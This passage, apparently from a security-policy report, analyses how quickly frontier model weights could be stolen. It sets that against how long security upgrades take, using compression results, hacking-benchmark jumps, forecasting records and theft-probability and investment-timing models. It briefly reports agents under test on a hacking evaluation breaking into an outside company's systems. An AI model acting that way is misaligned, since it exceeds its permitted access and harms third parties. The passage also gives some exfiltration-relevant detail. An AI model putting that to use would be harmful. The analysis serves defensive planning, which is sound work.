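| 1.5 billion parameters (uncompressed: 56.5%) | 8-fold | 55.5% | 1.0 points |
| | 14-fold | 54.9% | 1.6 points |
| | 28-fold | 48.4% | 8.1 points |
| 7 billion parameters (uncompressed: 70.5%) | 5-fold | 65.5% | 5.0 points |
| | 7-fold | 61.2% | 9.3 points |
| | 11-fold | 48.5% | 22.0 points |

The paper describes the second row as 16-fold compression with a loss of only 1.6%, although the bits per parameter imply closer to 14-fold. The typical probability that model gave to the correct next word in ordinary web text also fell by about a third, a decline that barely shows up in the knowledge test. At 7 billion parameters, an 11-fold reduction removed about half of what the model scored above chance. The paper's method still beat an existing compression method, which scored 34.0% at the same size,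 but a thief cares about the comparison with the original model. At the 5-fold reduction, the existing method did just as well.

Different amounts of repair training may explain part of the difference. The 7-billion-parameter model got 50 million tokens and the smaller model got a billion, so a thief willing to train for longer might do better than the results in the table. The time estimate assumes a 32-fold reduction, but no row in the table achieves that without a substantial loss. With the 5-fold reduction, the text-and-image theft would take about 22 days instead of 3.7.

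Tests on small models can't show how well a frontier model, with perhaps hundreds of times as many parameters, would compress. There are reasons to expect larger models to compress better. Brown and colleagues found that a model with 70 billion parameters could shrink 160-fold while its weights stayed close to the originals. But they did not run full evaluations on the compressed model, and even small changes to the weights can make a model perform worse. A general-knowledge test also doesn't measure well the abilities that would make a model worth stealing after a capability jump, such as breaking into computer networks over hours of unsupervised work. Small errors might add up over a long task, or might not matter. Until someone tests compressed models on such tasks, it seems reasonable to plan for a five- to sixteen-fold reduction and to treat 100-fold as unproven.

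Brown and colleagues also tried changing the weights to make theft harder. Training a model to resist compression raised the cost of compressing it by only 3–10%. They also continually rearranged the weights so that pieces taken at different times would not fit together, but this was partly reversible. A hidden mark that identifies where and when a copy left the developer worked best. It takes a tenth of a second to add and survived further training, although nobody deliberately tried to remove it. The mark could help investigators after a theft, but it would not lengthen T.

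### Making the stolen copy run

A thief then needs chips with enough memory to hold the model. The best current AI chips hold roughly 200 to 300 gigabytes each, so one copy of a 2-terabyte model needs at least seven to ten of them, which a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent. The thief also needs software that fits the model's architecture and people who know how to run very large models. A state that has trained such people in advance on published models of similar size might finish this stage in days. Without that preparation, it could take weeks or longer.

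A heavily compressed copy also needs repair. To repair the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Brown and colleagues used about one seven-thousandth as much text as its original training had. If the same share were enough for GPT-4, which cost $78 million to train, the repair would cost about $11,000, and even a hundred times as much text would cost about $1.1 million. The weaker results at 7 billion parameters suggest that a large model would need a bigger share.

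### The case that theft is slow

Many of the fast times above come from criminals attacking ordinary companies, so they may not apply to a state attacking a frontier developer. Much of the year or more that RAND allows for a state operation is preparation, such as studying the target, finding unknown flaws and recruiting insiders. The 122-day median for espionage is long partly because spies who want to stay hidden often move slowly. A thief also needs computing power and skilled staff, which only some governments and companies have in large amounts.

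If an attacker starts from nothing after hearing about a new model, T may be about a year. The theft still succeeds if the attacker decides to steal the weights early enough. The table shows how long the attacker can wait after the weights become valuable and still finish before the upgrade is complete. It assumes that the developer had no warning time and that the attacker needs either ten days from inside or twelve months from outside.

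| Upgrade latency (L) | Already inside, T = 10 days | Starting outside, T = 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months (AI-assisted crash programme, existing chips) | Up to 9.7 months | Too late from the start |
| 21 months (ordinary schedule, existing chips) | Up to 20.7 months | Up to 9 months |
| 33 months (chip features still to be designed) | Up to 32.7 months | Up to 21 months |

The argument that theft is slow matters most for a developer that can finish its security upgrade in about 10 months, because a year-long operation would then be too late. On the slower upgrade schedules, even an attacker who starts outside the network and needs a full year has months to spare. So the disagreement depends largely on whether a capable intelligence service already has a foothold in the developer's network. That is plausible for companies as prominent as the leading AI developers, given how many operations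 RAND thinks the top cyber powers can run, and a developer whose logs go back only 90 days would struggle to rule it out.

The thief's need for chips is a weaker objection to a short T. A thief without enough chips can keep the weights and run them when more chips arrive. But a shortage limits how many copies the thief can run at once, and so how much harm the theft can do in the first months.

### Weights and methods

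Algorithmic secrets, the techniques that make training cheaper or models better, are much easier to transfer than weights. A developer's secrets might fit into a 10-megabyte document, which would take about 14 minutes to transfer at 1 gigabyte a day. The 2-terabyte model would take 2,000 days at the same rate. An egress limit therefore gives algorithmic secrets much less protection than it gives weights.

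Stolen methods take longer than stolen weights to turn into a working model, because the thief still has to train one, and the result may not match the original. Thieves who want a particular model's abilities soon after a capability jump will therefore prefer its weights. A rival with plenty of chips might get more lasting value from the methods, which it can use to build later models.

Some competitors copy a model without breaking in, by training their own model on the original's answers to ordinary users. Kutscher lists this among the threats to AI companies' intellectual property. In the earlier research that Brown and colleagues review, the copies usually perform significantly worse than the original. But the copier needs only a customer account, so stronger security around the weights does not slow this down.

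## Capability jumps and who learns of them first

A developer starts upgrading security when it learns that a model needs more protection, and an attacker starts trying to steal the model when they learn that it is worth stealing, so the outcome depends partly on who finds out first.

Whether a new ability counts as a capability jump depends on the developer's plans as well as on the model. Suppose a developer expects its models to be able to break into well-defended networks by January 2028 and schedules SL4 for that month. If the ability arrives then, there is no jump, even if the previous model had no trace of it. If it arrives in March 2027, the jump is ten months, even if the ability had been improving steadily for years. Measuring the jump in months instead of test points makes it easy to compare with upgrade latency.

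Some sudden changes are easy to predict. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Olsson and colleagues analyzed 34 language models. Every model with more than one layer abruptly got better at using earlier text to predict later text, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Anyone training another similar model could have predicted roughly when that change would happen.

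### Where jumps come from

A training run sometimes produces a better model than expected. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports testing two OpenAI models on 226 hacking challenges that use real systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. Nobody could have measured that gain before the new weights existed.

A model can also improve after its developer first tests it. In 2026 Anthropic produced a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) of its Mythos Preview model. The earlier checkpoint had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer one did so in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer checkpoint also broke into a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

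Better tools can have a similar effect without changing the weights. A thief's copy gets no benefit from the developer's later training, but it can use any tools that become available. Weights that nobody would bother to steal in January could be dangerous by December if someone publishes better software for running them as agents. A thief with enough computing power could also train the copy further.

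In other cases, the model already has the ability and the developer discovers it late. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how far a model's abilities extend beyond the test, and OpenAI also worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which the same weights could presumably have done on the day of the perfect score.

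### Two jumps measured in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and measures whether AI models can break into them without human help. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step attack described above on the simulated network of a small, weakly defended company. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

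The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier networks, it had no deliberately weak path for models to find. The AI Security Institute published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs below are from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

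| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company would probably be harder to break into. But GPT-5.6 Sol faced no defenders either, so their absence can't explain why it always failed and the newer models always succeeded. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result is a better guide to what a thief could do with a stolen copy than to what ordinary users can do.

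The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". If the people who built the test were surprised, a developer with similar expectations could have been unprepared too. The result also matters for theft time, because the estimate that an outside attacker might need twelve months to break in is based on human teams. An attacker with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra might need much less time.

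*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of much broader abilities, made of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and in November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3%.

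Better testing conditions account for part of the rise. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second AI agent criticised the work until it judged the work satisfactory or the budget ran out. The center did not measure how much of the rise came from these changes.

The score rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, doubling fairly steadily every three months or so. This rise would have been a large surprise to someone who expected a few more points each year, but someone who noticed the doubling early would have forecast it roughly correctly.

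### Sudden abilities or sudden scores

On Zero Energy, one model always fails and its successor always succeeds. Researchers argued about such jumps in 2022 and 2023. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, are missing from small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring might create the suddenness. A test that accepts only exact answers gives no credit for getting closer, while the probability that a model assigns to the right words can rise smoothly.

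Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen in hacking. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, the model has the same independent chance p of succeeding at each, and one failure ends the attempt. The model then has a p^32 chance of completing the attack.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model whose success rate on each step of a long task improves from 90% to 99% goes from almost always failing the task to usually completing it. Something like this may have happened with OpenAI's models. Their success rate on Irregular's 226 separate challenges rose from 15% to 38%, a large increase but a much smaller one than on Zero Energy.

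Later research has not settled the argument in favour of smooth progress. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes even in very small models. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), cites a case in which two models had the same perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but very different abilities. A developer that tracked only perplexity during training could miss the ability it was worried about.

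The sudden rise in completed attacks matters for security whatever its cause, because a thief wants a model that can complete an attack. The underlying progress might give warning. A developer that records how far each attempt gets could see the chance of success at each step rise from 90% to 95% while nearly every full attack still fails.

### Three dates

Three dates determine how much time a developer has:

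- the date the capability exists, when the weights can do the dangerous thing with the tools then available;
- the date the developer knows, when it has enough evidence to start an upgrade;
- the date the attacker knows, when a potential thief has enough evidence to decide to take the weights.

A developer or attacker with a good enough forecast can know about a capability before it exists. The dates when the capability appears, the developer learns of it, and the attacker learns of it can therefore fall in six orders. In the hypothetical cases below, the capability appears on day 0, the upgrade takes 360 days, and an attacker who is already inside needs ten days to complete the theft. The upgrade is assumed to stop the theft if it finishes first.

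| Order of the dates | Developer starts | Attacker decides | Warning time | Upgrade works | Attacker could have a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, capability, attacker | Day −320 | Day 60 | 320 days | Day 40 | Never: day 70 is too late |
| Developer, attacker, capability | Day −320 | Day −30 | 320 days | Day 40 | By day 10 |
| Attacker, developer, capability | Day −320 | Day −400 | 320 days | Day 40 | By day 10 |
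| Capability, developer, attacker | Day 20 | Day 60 | None | Day 380 | Day 70 |
| Capability, attacker, developer | Day 90 | Day 60 | None | Day 450 | Day 70 |
| Attacker, capability, developer | Day 20 | Day −30 | None | Day 380 | By day 10 |

If a capability arrives before the developer knows about it, the developer has no warning time. The date the attacker learns of the capability doesn't change the warning time, but it determines whether a partial warning is enough. With 320 days of warning, the upgrade is finished 40 days after the capability arrives. That is soon enough against an attacker who takes 60 days to notice the model, but not against one who was already waiting for the next model, whatever it turned out to be. Intelligence services may well wait for the leading developers' models in this way, since each new flagship is likely to be worth having.

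In early August 2026, OpenAI spent a few days testing Astra, a model still in development. Under OpenAI's policy, a model is "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company decided one night that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and announced this the next day, 7 August. It was also tightening the protection of the model's weights. On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, it confirmed the rating.

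The capability probably came first, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell by how long. OpenAI knew by 6 August, and everyone else knew a day later. Attackers who read the announcement learned of it with almost no delay, and a spy with access to internal messages could have seen the results as they came in. OpenAI's openness let defenders elsewhere prepare, but it also removed any time that secrecy might have gained.

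OpenAI had a kind of advance notice in February, when it first treated a model as "High", the rating below Critical. If it had started a full security upgrade then, it would have had about six months before Astra's results, less than even the 10 months that an AI-assisted crash programme might take. Acting on suspicion is faster than waiting for proof, and Anthropic did something similar in 2025 when it protected Claude Opus 4 before settling what the model could do. But to leave time for an upgrade, the suspicion has to come much earlier than a few days before the proof.

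### How good the forecasts were

A developer can get that much notice only from forecasts. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and then just slightly.

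Some forecasting errors were large. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had forecast 97% for 2030, more than three years later. In a 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

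Forecasts of shorter-term progress were closer. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a person three hours with 80% reliability, as measured by the research group METR. Models reached that level in April, about eight months early.

These errors directly reduce warning time. Suppose a developer's security upgrade takes 21 months, and the developer starts it 21 months before it expects a dangerous capability. If the capability arrives eight months early, the developer has had 13 months of warning, and its weights are exposed for the eight months it still needs to finish the upgrade. If the capability arrives three years early, the developer has not yet started, and neither would a developer that planned to start 33 months ahead because its upgrade takes that long.

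Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found more accurate forecasts in a survey of 421 people. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were slightly too high on a coding test and nearly exact on a set of machine-learning research problems.

The same forecasters underestimated the abilities that would make weights most attractive to thieves. They expected a top score of 62% on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, but the best model scored 82%. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. They made these underestimates even though half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

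Todd gives two reasons for the early misses. It was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell between the faster and slower trends. Todd also underestimated how quickly steady exponential progress raises a score, since going from 2% to 4% is the same size step as going from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and the forecasts improved. Others can make the same correction, so future errors may be smaller than those of 2025.

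A developer's own leaders may be its best available source on when capability jumps will come. Todd estimates that what such leaders said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. Security planned around their dates would usually have been ready on time or up to a year early. But AI progress sped up during the period he looked at, and if it slowed, their predictions could be early by much more.

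### Testing before training ends

A developer can also test checkpoints of a model during training and set an alarm level below the score it considers dangerous. The gap between the two is the safety margin. The alarm gives enough warning only if the model takes at least as long to cross that gap as the developer takes to upgrade its security.

With rapid progress, this requires a very large margin. If a score doubles every d months, the alarm level for an upgrade lasting L months is:

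alarm level = dangerous level / 2^(L/d)

One example is a capability that becomes dangerous at a score of 40%, with scores doubling every three months, roughly as they did on the Remote Labor Index. That index doesn't measure a capability that would require SL4, but it illustrates how fast scores can rise.

| Upgrade latency | Alarm level needed |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 32% |
| 3 months | 20% |
| 10 months | 4% |
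| 21 months | 0.3% |

For a 21-month upgrade, the alarm would have to go off when the model succeeded on about one task in 320. Few tests could distinguish that from luck, and a developer using such an alarm might as well assume that every new model needs the upgrade. Tests during a four-month training run also can't give more than four months of warning. Testing is therefore useful mainly for steps that take weeks, while a full upgrade needs a forecast made one or two models earlier.

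Early tests can also underestimate a model. A half-trained checkpoint may not yet have been trained to use tools, and a weak test setup can hide what the model could do with better software. A developer can partly correct for this by giving test models generous tools and budgets, as the Center for AI Safety did, and by adding a margin for tools that don't exist yet. There is no reliable way to decide how large that margin should be.

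Frequent testing also needs cheap scoring, which is less reliable on new models. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it on older models, whose combined success rate was 3.3%. For the newer GPT-5.5, the automated judge reported a success rate of 17.9%, while human judges reported 6.25%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. This error would have caused a false alarm, but a judge that scored too low would have delayed a real one.

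Capability tests can also be dangerous. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen the isolation and monitoring around it. A developer that tests for hacking ability before securing its test environment may learn of the capability from a real break-in, at the same time as everyone else.

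## How the time gap changes the precautionary default

A developer that waits for test results before starting a 10- to 33-month upgrade will be too late to protect the model it has just tested. RAND drew the practical lesson in 2024, when it wrote that adequate security would need investment "starting today" if AI became much more capable within a few years. The argument runs like this:

1. Nobody can take back stolen weights.
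2. A security upgrade takes longer than the warning that a developer gets.
3. Attackers try harder once they know what the weights are worth.
4. Emergency measures can't keep out every attacker during the upgrade.
5. The developer must therefore choose its security level before it knows what the model can do.

Each of the first four claims can be disputed. Even if all four are true, the conclusion still depends on the cost of early security, because a developer might reasonably accept a small risk of theft to avoid a very large expense.

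### Testing the premises

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, says that having a model's weights is functionally equivalent to having trained it. But thieves lack the reputational, legal and commercial reasons that developers have to deploy models safely, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts.

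A theft can't be undone, but its harm may fade because better models will make the stolen one outdated. How much this weakens the argument for precaution depends on how quickly the stolen model loses value compared with the length of the exposure window.

The claim that upgrades take longer than warnings is best supported for the highest security levels. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish thought SL5 could take five years of research and development. In May 2025, Thiergart thought human-level AI might be less than two years away. If both were right, a developer that started work on SL5 that month would have left its most valuable weights exposed for about three years. Nevo's later plan would take two to three years, which would cut the exposure to a year or less.

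The case for choosing a security level from a forecast, before anyone has tested the model, would hold even if forecasts improved enough for warning times to cover the whole upgrade. A developer that started 21 months ahead on a good forecast would have no exposure window, but it would still have chosen its security level before testing the model. The case would fail only if upgrades became so short that tests during training gave enough notice.

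The evidence that attackers try harder to steal more valuable weights is indirect, since intelligence services don't publish their priorities. If the strongest services already want every frontier model, the case for early security is even stronger, because the weights are at risk as soon as they exist. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expects attackers to target post-trained weights first. Post-training is the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and use tools. The company would in principle protect weights from earlier stages too, which makes sense because a capable thief could do the post-training itself.

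A better objection is that if a developer could hide an AI model's abilities, attackers would have no reason to try harder. A model of theft risk can show how the benefit of secrecy depends on how long the secret lasts.

The objection to the claim about emergency measures is that one of them works almost perfectly. The developer could stop using the model, encrypt the weights, split the key among several people and lock the only copy in an offline vault until the upgrade was finished. But it would lose the use of the model until then. If the upgrade takes 21 months and there is a 20% chance of needing it, the expected loss is 4.2 months of use, so upgrading early is still the better choice if it costs less than those months are worth. For a one-month upgrade, the expected loss is only about six days of use, and waiting looks much more attractive. The length of the upgrade therefore matters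 even to a developer willing to lock its model away. Measures that leave the model running disrupt the developer less but only reduce the risk.

### The chance of theft during the exposure window

Suppose that successful thefts happen at random, at an average rate of λ per year, for as long as valuable weights sit behind inadequate security. If one divides the exposure window, G, into many short steps, the chance of a theft in each step is λ times the step's length. The weights are safe only if every step passes without a theft. As the steps get shorter, the chance of that approaches exp(−λG), where exp is the exponential function and G is in years. So:

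chance of theft = 1 − exp(−λG)

For illustration, take λ = 0.4, or two successful thefts every five years on average. With a 24-month upgrade and no warning, λG is 0.8 and the chance of theft is 55%. Six months of warning shortens the window to 18 months and lowers the chance to 45%. The table applies the same rate to other upgrade times, including the three estimates of 10, 21 and 33 months.

| Upgrade latency | Chance of theft with no warning | Chance of theft with six months' warning |
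|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3% | None: the upgrade finishes first |
| 10 months | 28% | 12% |
| 21 months | 50% | 39% |
| 24 months | 55% | 45% |
| 33 months | 67% | 59% |

Six months of warning cuts the risk of theft by more than half for a 10-month upgrade, but by only about an eighth for a 33-month one. When an upgrade takes very long, a theft has probably happened before the last few months, so removing those months makes less difference.

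Nobody has measured λ, and the public record seems to suggest a lower rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although it notes other breaches at leading AI companies, including one that affected Microsoft's email systems. If five leading developers had each faced a rate of 0.4 for three years, we would expect six thefts, and the chance of none would be about one in 400. If every theft became public, a rate much above 0.2 would be hard to believe.

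But thefts by spies often stay secret. If only one theft in ten became public, there would still be a 55% chance of no publicly known thefts at a theft rate of λ = 0.4. Past models were also less dangerous, so attackers had less reason to steal them. The record therefore can neither support nor rule out a rate of 0.4 for weights that strong attackers know to be valuable, which is the rate that matters here.

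The theft rate λ may rise once attackers learn what the model can do. Suppose it is 0.1 per year while they are unaware and 0.5 per year afterwards. The chance of theft over 24 months is then 63% if they learn at once, 45% if the secret lasts a year and 18% if it lasts the whole period. A year of secrecy would therefore be valuable, if the developer could keep its test results from spies already inside its systems.

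The formula also treats theft as possible from the first day. If every attacker starts outside the network when the window opens and needs at least a year, no theft can happen in the first year. The chance of theft then falls from 55% to 33% for a 24-month window, and to zero for a 10-month window. The correction makes almost no difference for an attacker who is already inside and needs ten days.

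### When early security is worth its cost

A developer that secures a model ahead of time pays an extra cost for certain. A developer that waits suffers a loss only if the model turns out to need the higher level and a thief also gets the weights before the upgrade is finished. Comparing the certain cost with the expected loss gives a break-even rule. Secure ahead if:

cost of securing ahead < chance that the model needs the level × chance of theft × loss from a theft

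Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model will need the security level. If the upgrade takes 24 months, the chance that the model needs the level and a thief takes the weights is 0.20 × 0.55, or 11%. Securing the model in advance is then worthwhile if the loss from theft would exceed about 9 times the cost of early security. If the upgrade takes one month, the chance is 0.20 × 0.033, or about 0.7%, and the loss would have to exceed about 150 times the cost. If early security costs $1 billion, the break-even loss is about $9 billion for the 24-month upgrade and $150 billion for the one-month upgrade.

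These numbers are illustrative, and the results change a lot with the theft rate. The next table gives the ratio of loss to cost at which early security becomes worthwhile, again assuming a 20% chance of need and no warning.

| Successful thefts per year (λ) | One-month upgrade | 10-month upgrade | 24-month upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,200 | 120 | 53 |
| 0.1 | 600 | 63 | 28 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 18 | 9 |
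| 1 | 63 | 9 | 6 |

At any of these rates, the ratio is 11 to 23 times lower for a 24-month upgrade than for a one-month upgrade. The claim that slow upgrades call for earlier decisions is therefore much more certain than any single number in the table. If the chance that the upgrade is needed is 5% instead of 20%, the ratio of 9 becomes 36.

The time gap changes the decision only for losses in a middle range. With λ = 0.4, that range is 9 to 150 times the cost, and within it the answer depends on how long the upgrade takes. A loss of 5 times the cost doesn't justify early security even for a two-year upgrade, and a loss of 1,000 times the cost justifies it even for a one-month upgrade. Someone who thinks a theft could be catastrophic on that scale will therefore want a high default however fast upgrades become, while someone who expects mainly commercial harm may not want one at all.

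The rule also assumes that early security works, which is generous because RAND's experts could not agree on how well SL4 would hold off states. If the higher level reduced the theft rate only from 0.4 to 0.1, the chance of theft over 24 months would fall from 55% to 18%. With a reduction of 37 percentage points, the break-even ratio would rise from 9 to about 14. If the higher level made no difference to the attackers who matter, no loss would justify paying for it.

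Two other simplifications make early security look worse than it is. First, a developer that waits still has to pay for the upgrade if the model needs it, so acting early wastes money only in the other 80% of cases. If the upgrade costs the same either way, the ratio falls from 9 to about 7. Second, early security can also protect later models. If each of the next four models has a separate 20% chance of needing that security level, there is a 59% chance that at least one will. However, the restrictions on researchers have a monthly cost, which a developer that starts early bears for longer.

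The company also doesn't bear all of the loss. If someone uses stolen weights to attack hospitals, most of the harm falls on the hospitals and their patients. Suppose the company bears a tenth of the total loss. Early security would then be worthwhile for the company only if the total loss exceeded about 90 times the cost, even though society would benefit once the loss exceeded about 9 times the cost. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* similarly argues that SL5 would need so much investment that a company's own incentives work against it. *Certified Safe* proposes that the government step in before training starts, partly because thieves can steal a model before it is deployed.

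### Older rules about timing

Organisations that depend on encryption face a similar problem, because they need to replace it before quantum computers can break it. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, Mosca (2015) warned that the replacement would be neither easy nor fast. He also warned that it should happen even sooner for systems that need long-term confidentiality, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once quantum computers can break the encryption. Under Mosca's inequality, some secrets will be exposed if the years the data must stay secret plus the years the replacement will take exceed the years until such quantum computers arrive.

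Replacement time in this rule corresponds to upgrade latency. The formula for the exposure window omits the time that data must stay secret, but should include it, because a thief can keep the weights until better tools make them more dangerous. Suppose that a developer expects such tools in 24 months, needs 21 months to upgrade, and thinks that a stolen copy stays useful for a year. Mosca's sum is 12 + 21 = 33 months, which exceeds the 24 months available by nine, even though the upgrade would finish three months before the tools arrive. Anyone who stole the weights between months 12 and 21 would still have a useful copy when the tools arrived.

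The comparison is imperfect because some of the measures SL5 requires don't exist yet, whereas Mosca wrote that workable replacements for vulnerable encryption already existed. A developer is therefore less sure of its upgrade time than an organisation replacing its encryption.

Winn Schwartau, a security writer, dealt with a much shorter timescale. *Time-based security explained* (Schwartau, 1998) gives formulas for measuring security in time, based on the rule that a defence must hold out for longer than it takes to detect and respond to an attack. In a later article, Schwartau applied this rule to a jewellery shop whose plate-glass window gives no protection against a hammer. The alarm goes off after one second and the robbers assume that the police need two minutes, so the shop is exposed for 121 seconds, and the owner should ask how much a robber can take in that time. A computer network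 with a ten-second alarm and a nine-minute response is exposed for 9 minutes and 10 seconds. In Times Higher Education, Schwartau argued that companies should speed up detection and response so that they rely less on barriers whose strength nobody can measure.

For model weights, the transfer time provides much of the protection. A team as fast as the one in Schwartau's example could stop the 27-minute transfer of a 2-terabyte model over a fast connection, but not the five-minute transfer of a copy compressed fivefold. The rule suits weights better than jewellery in one way, because a thief with a small part of a model has almost nothing, while a jewel robber gains something with every minute.

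Schwartau's rule is about whether a particular attack succeeds, so it is relevant to λ rather than to the length of the window. A developer can satisfy the rule against ordinary criminals and still need an upgrade, because the rule depends on noticing the attack. Spies who stay hidden for months can copy the weights slowly, so response time doesn't matter.

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), by Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel, shows that a firm that can delay an irreversible investment should make it only when the benefits exceed the costs by some margin, which grows as the future becomes more uncertain. If the firm waits, it may learn that the project is a bad idea and avoid the expense. Its right to invest later is like a financial option, which it gives up when it spends the money. This reasoning seems to apply to a developer deciding whether to put up a shielded building that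 it may not need and could hardly resell.

The break-even rule already includes most of this benefit, because it compares early security with waiting for test results, and a developer who waits avoids the cost in 80% of cases. The developer could also wait a few months for a better forecast and then decide. Whether that is wise depends on how long the upgrade takes.

Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange studied this effect in *Investment Lags* (1996). In *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (2000), Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello reached a similar result about timing. They modeled an electricity company that must meet uncertain demand and cannot control it by changing prices. Unmet demand and unused capacity are both costly. More uncertainty makes the company wait longer when a plant takes one year to build. With an eight-year construction time, uncertainty has much less effect, and for plausible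 values it leads the company to build slightly sooner and smaller. If future costs count as much as present ones and construction takes long enough, the best plan is the same as if the company knew future demand exactly.

An example with invented numbers shows why a lag can reverse the usual advice. Suppose that a month with exposed weights is 19 times as bad for a developer as a month of security it doesn't yet need. The developer should then finish the upgrade when there is a 5% chance that the dangerous capability has already arrived. Finishing a month later would avoid one unit of loss in 95% of cases and add 19 units in the other 5%, so the expected loss would stay the same. Suppose also that the developer's best guess is that the capability will arrive in 36 months, and that its forecast errors follow a bell curve.

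| Typical forecast error (standard deviation) | Finish the upgrade by | Start a 21-month upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Month 29 | Month 8 |
| 12 months | Month 16 | Five months ago |

A developer who is less certain when the capability will arrive has to start upgrading sooner, because greater uncertainty makes an early arrival more likely, and an early arrival does far more harm than a late one. If the upgrade took one month, the developer could wait for test results and would be exposed for only a month, so uncertainty about the date would matter much less.

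Other economic models disagree about how uncertainty affects investment when projects take time to build. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, solved a modified version of Bar-Ilan and Strange's model and found that, with a long lag, uncertainty encourages investment when it is low but discourages it when it is high. In *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty* (2014), more uncertainty always delays investment, and the length of construction doesn't change the delay. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, found that longer lags and greater uncertainty normally make firms hold out for a better return, unless the project is easy to reverse or its value is growing fast. A shielded building is hard to reverse, but the need for security could grow very fast if AI capabilities keep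 improving at their recent pace.

The growth rate explains much of the disagreement. In an example that uses the values from *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty* (Delaney, 2022), a project costs 100, its value grows by 10% a year, and the investor should wait until it is worth about 235. If the project takes two years to start working, Delaney's formula lowers that threshold to about 192, because the value will keep growing during the delay.

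Delaney also found that a lag can have the opposite effect on investors who distrust their own probabilities and plan for the worst plausible case. With the same values and a two-year lag, this happens only if that worst case is the project's value shrinking by about 40% a year. Such investors fear paying for something that turns out to be worthless. A developer's worst case is more likely to be that the model is dangerous and the security isn't ready, so caution would favour starting early.

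Companies tend to wait when they are uncertain. Carruth, Dickerson and Henley (1998) reviewed the evidence in *What Do We Know About Investment Under Uncertainty?* and concluded that greater uncertainty generally goes with lower investment, though they questioned the reliability of the methods. This is a reason to expect AI developers to put off security spending when they are unsure what their next model can do. The studies of lags, however, suggest that when an upgrade takes years, uncertainty is a weak reason to wait and may be a reason to start sooner.

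### Do stolen weights lose their value?

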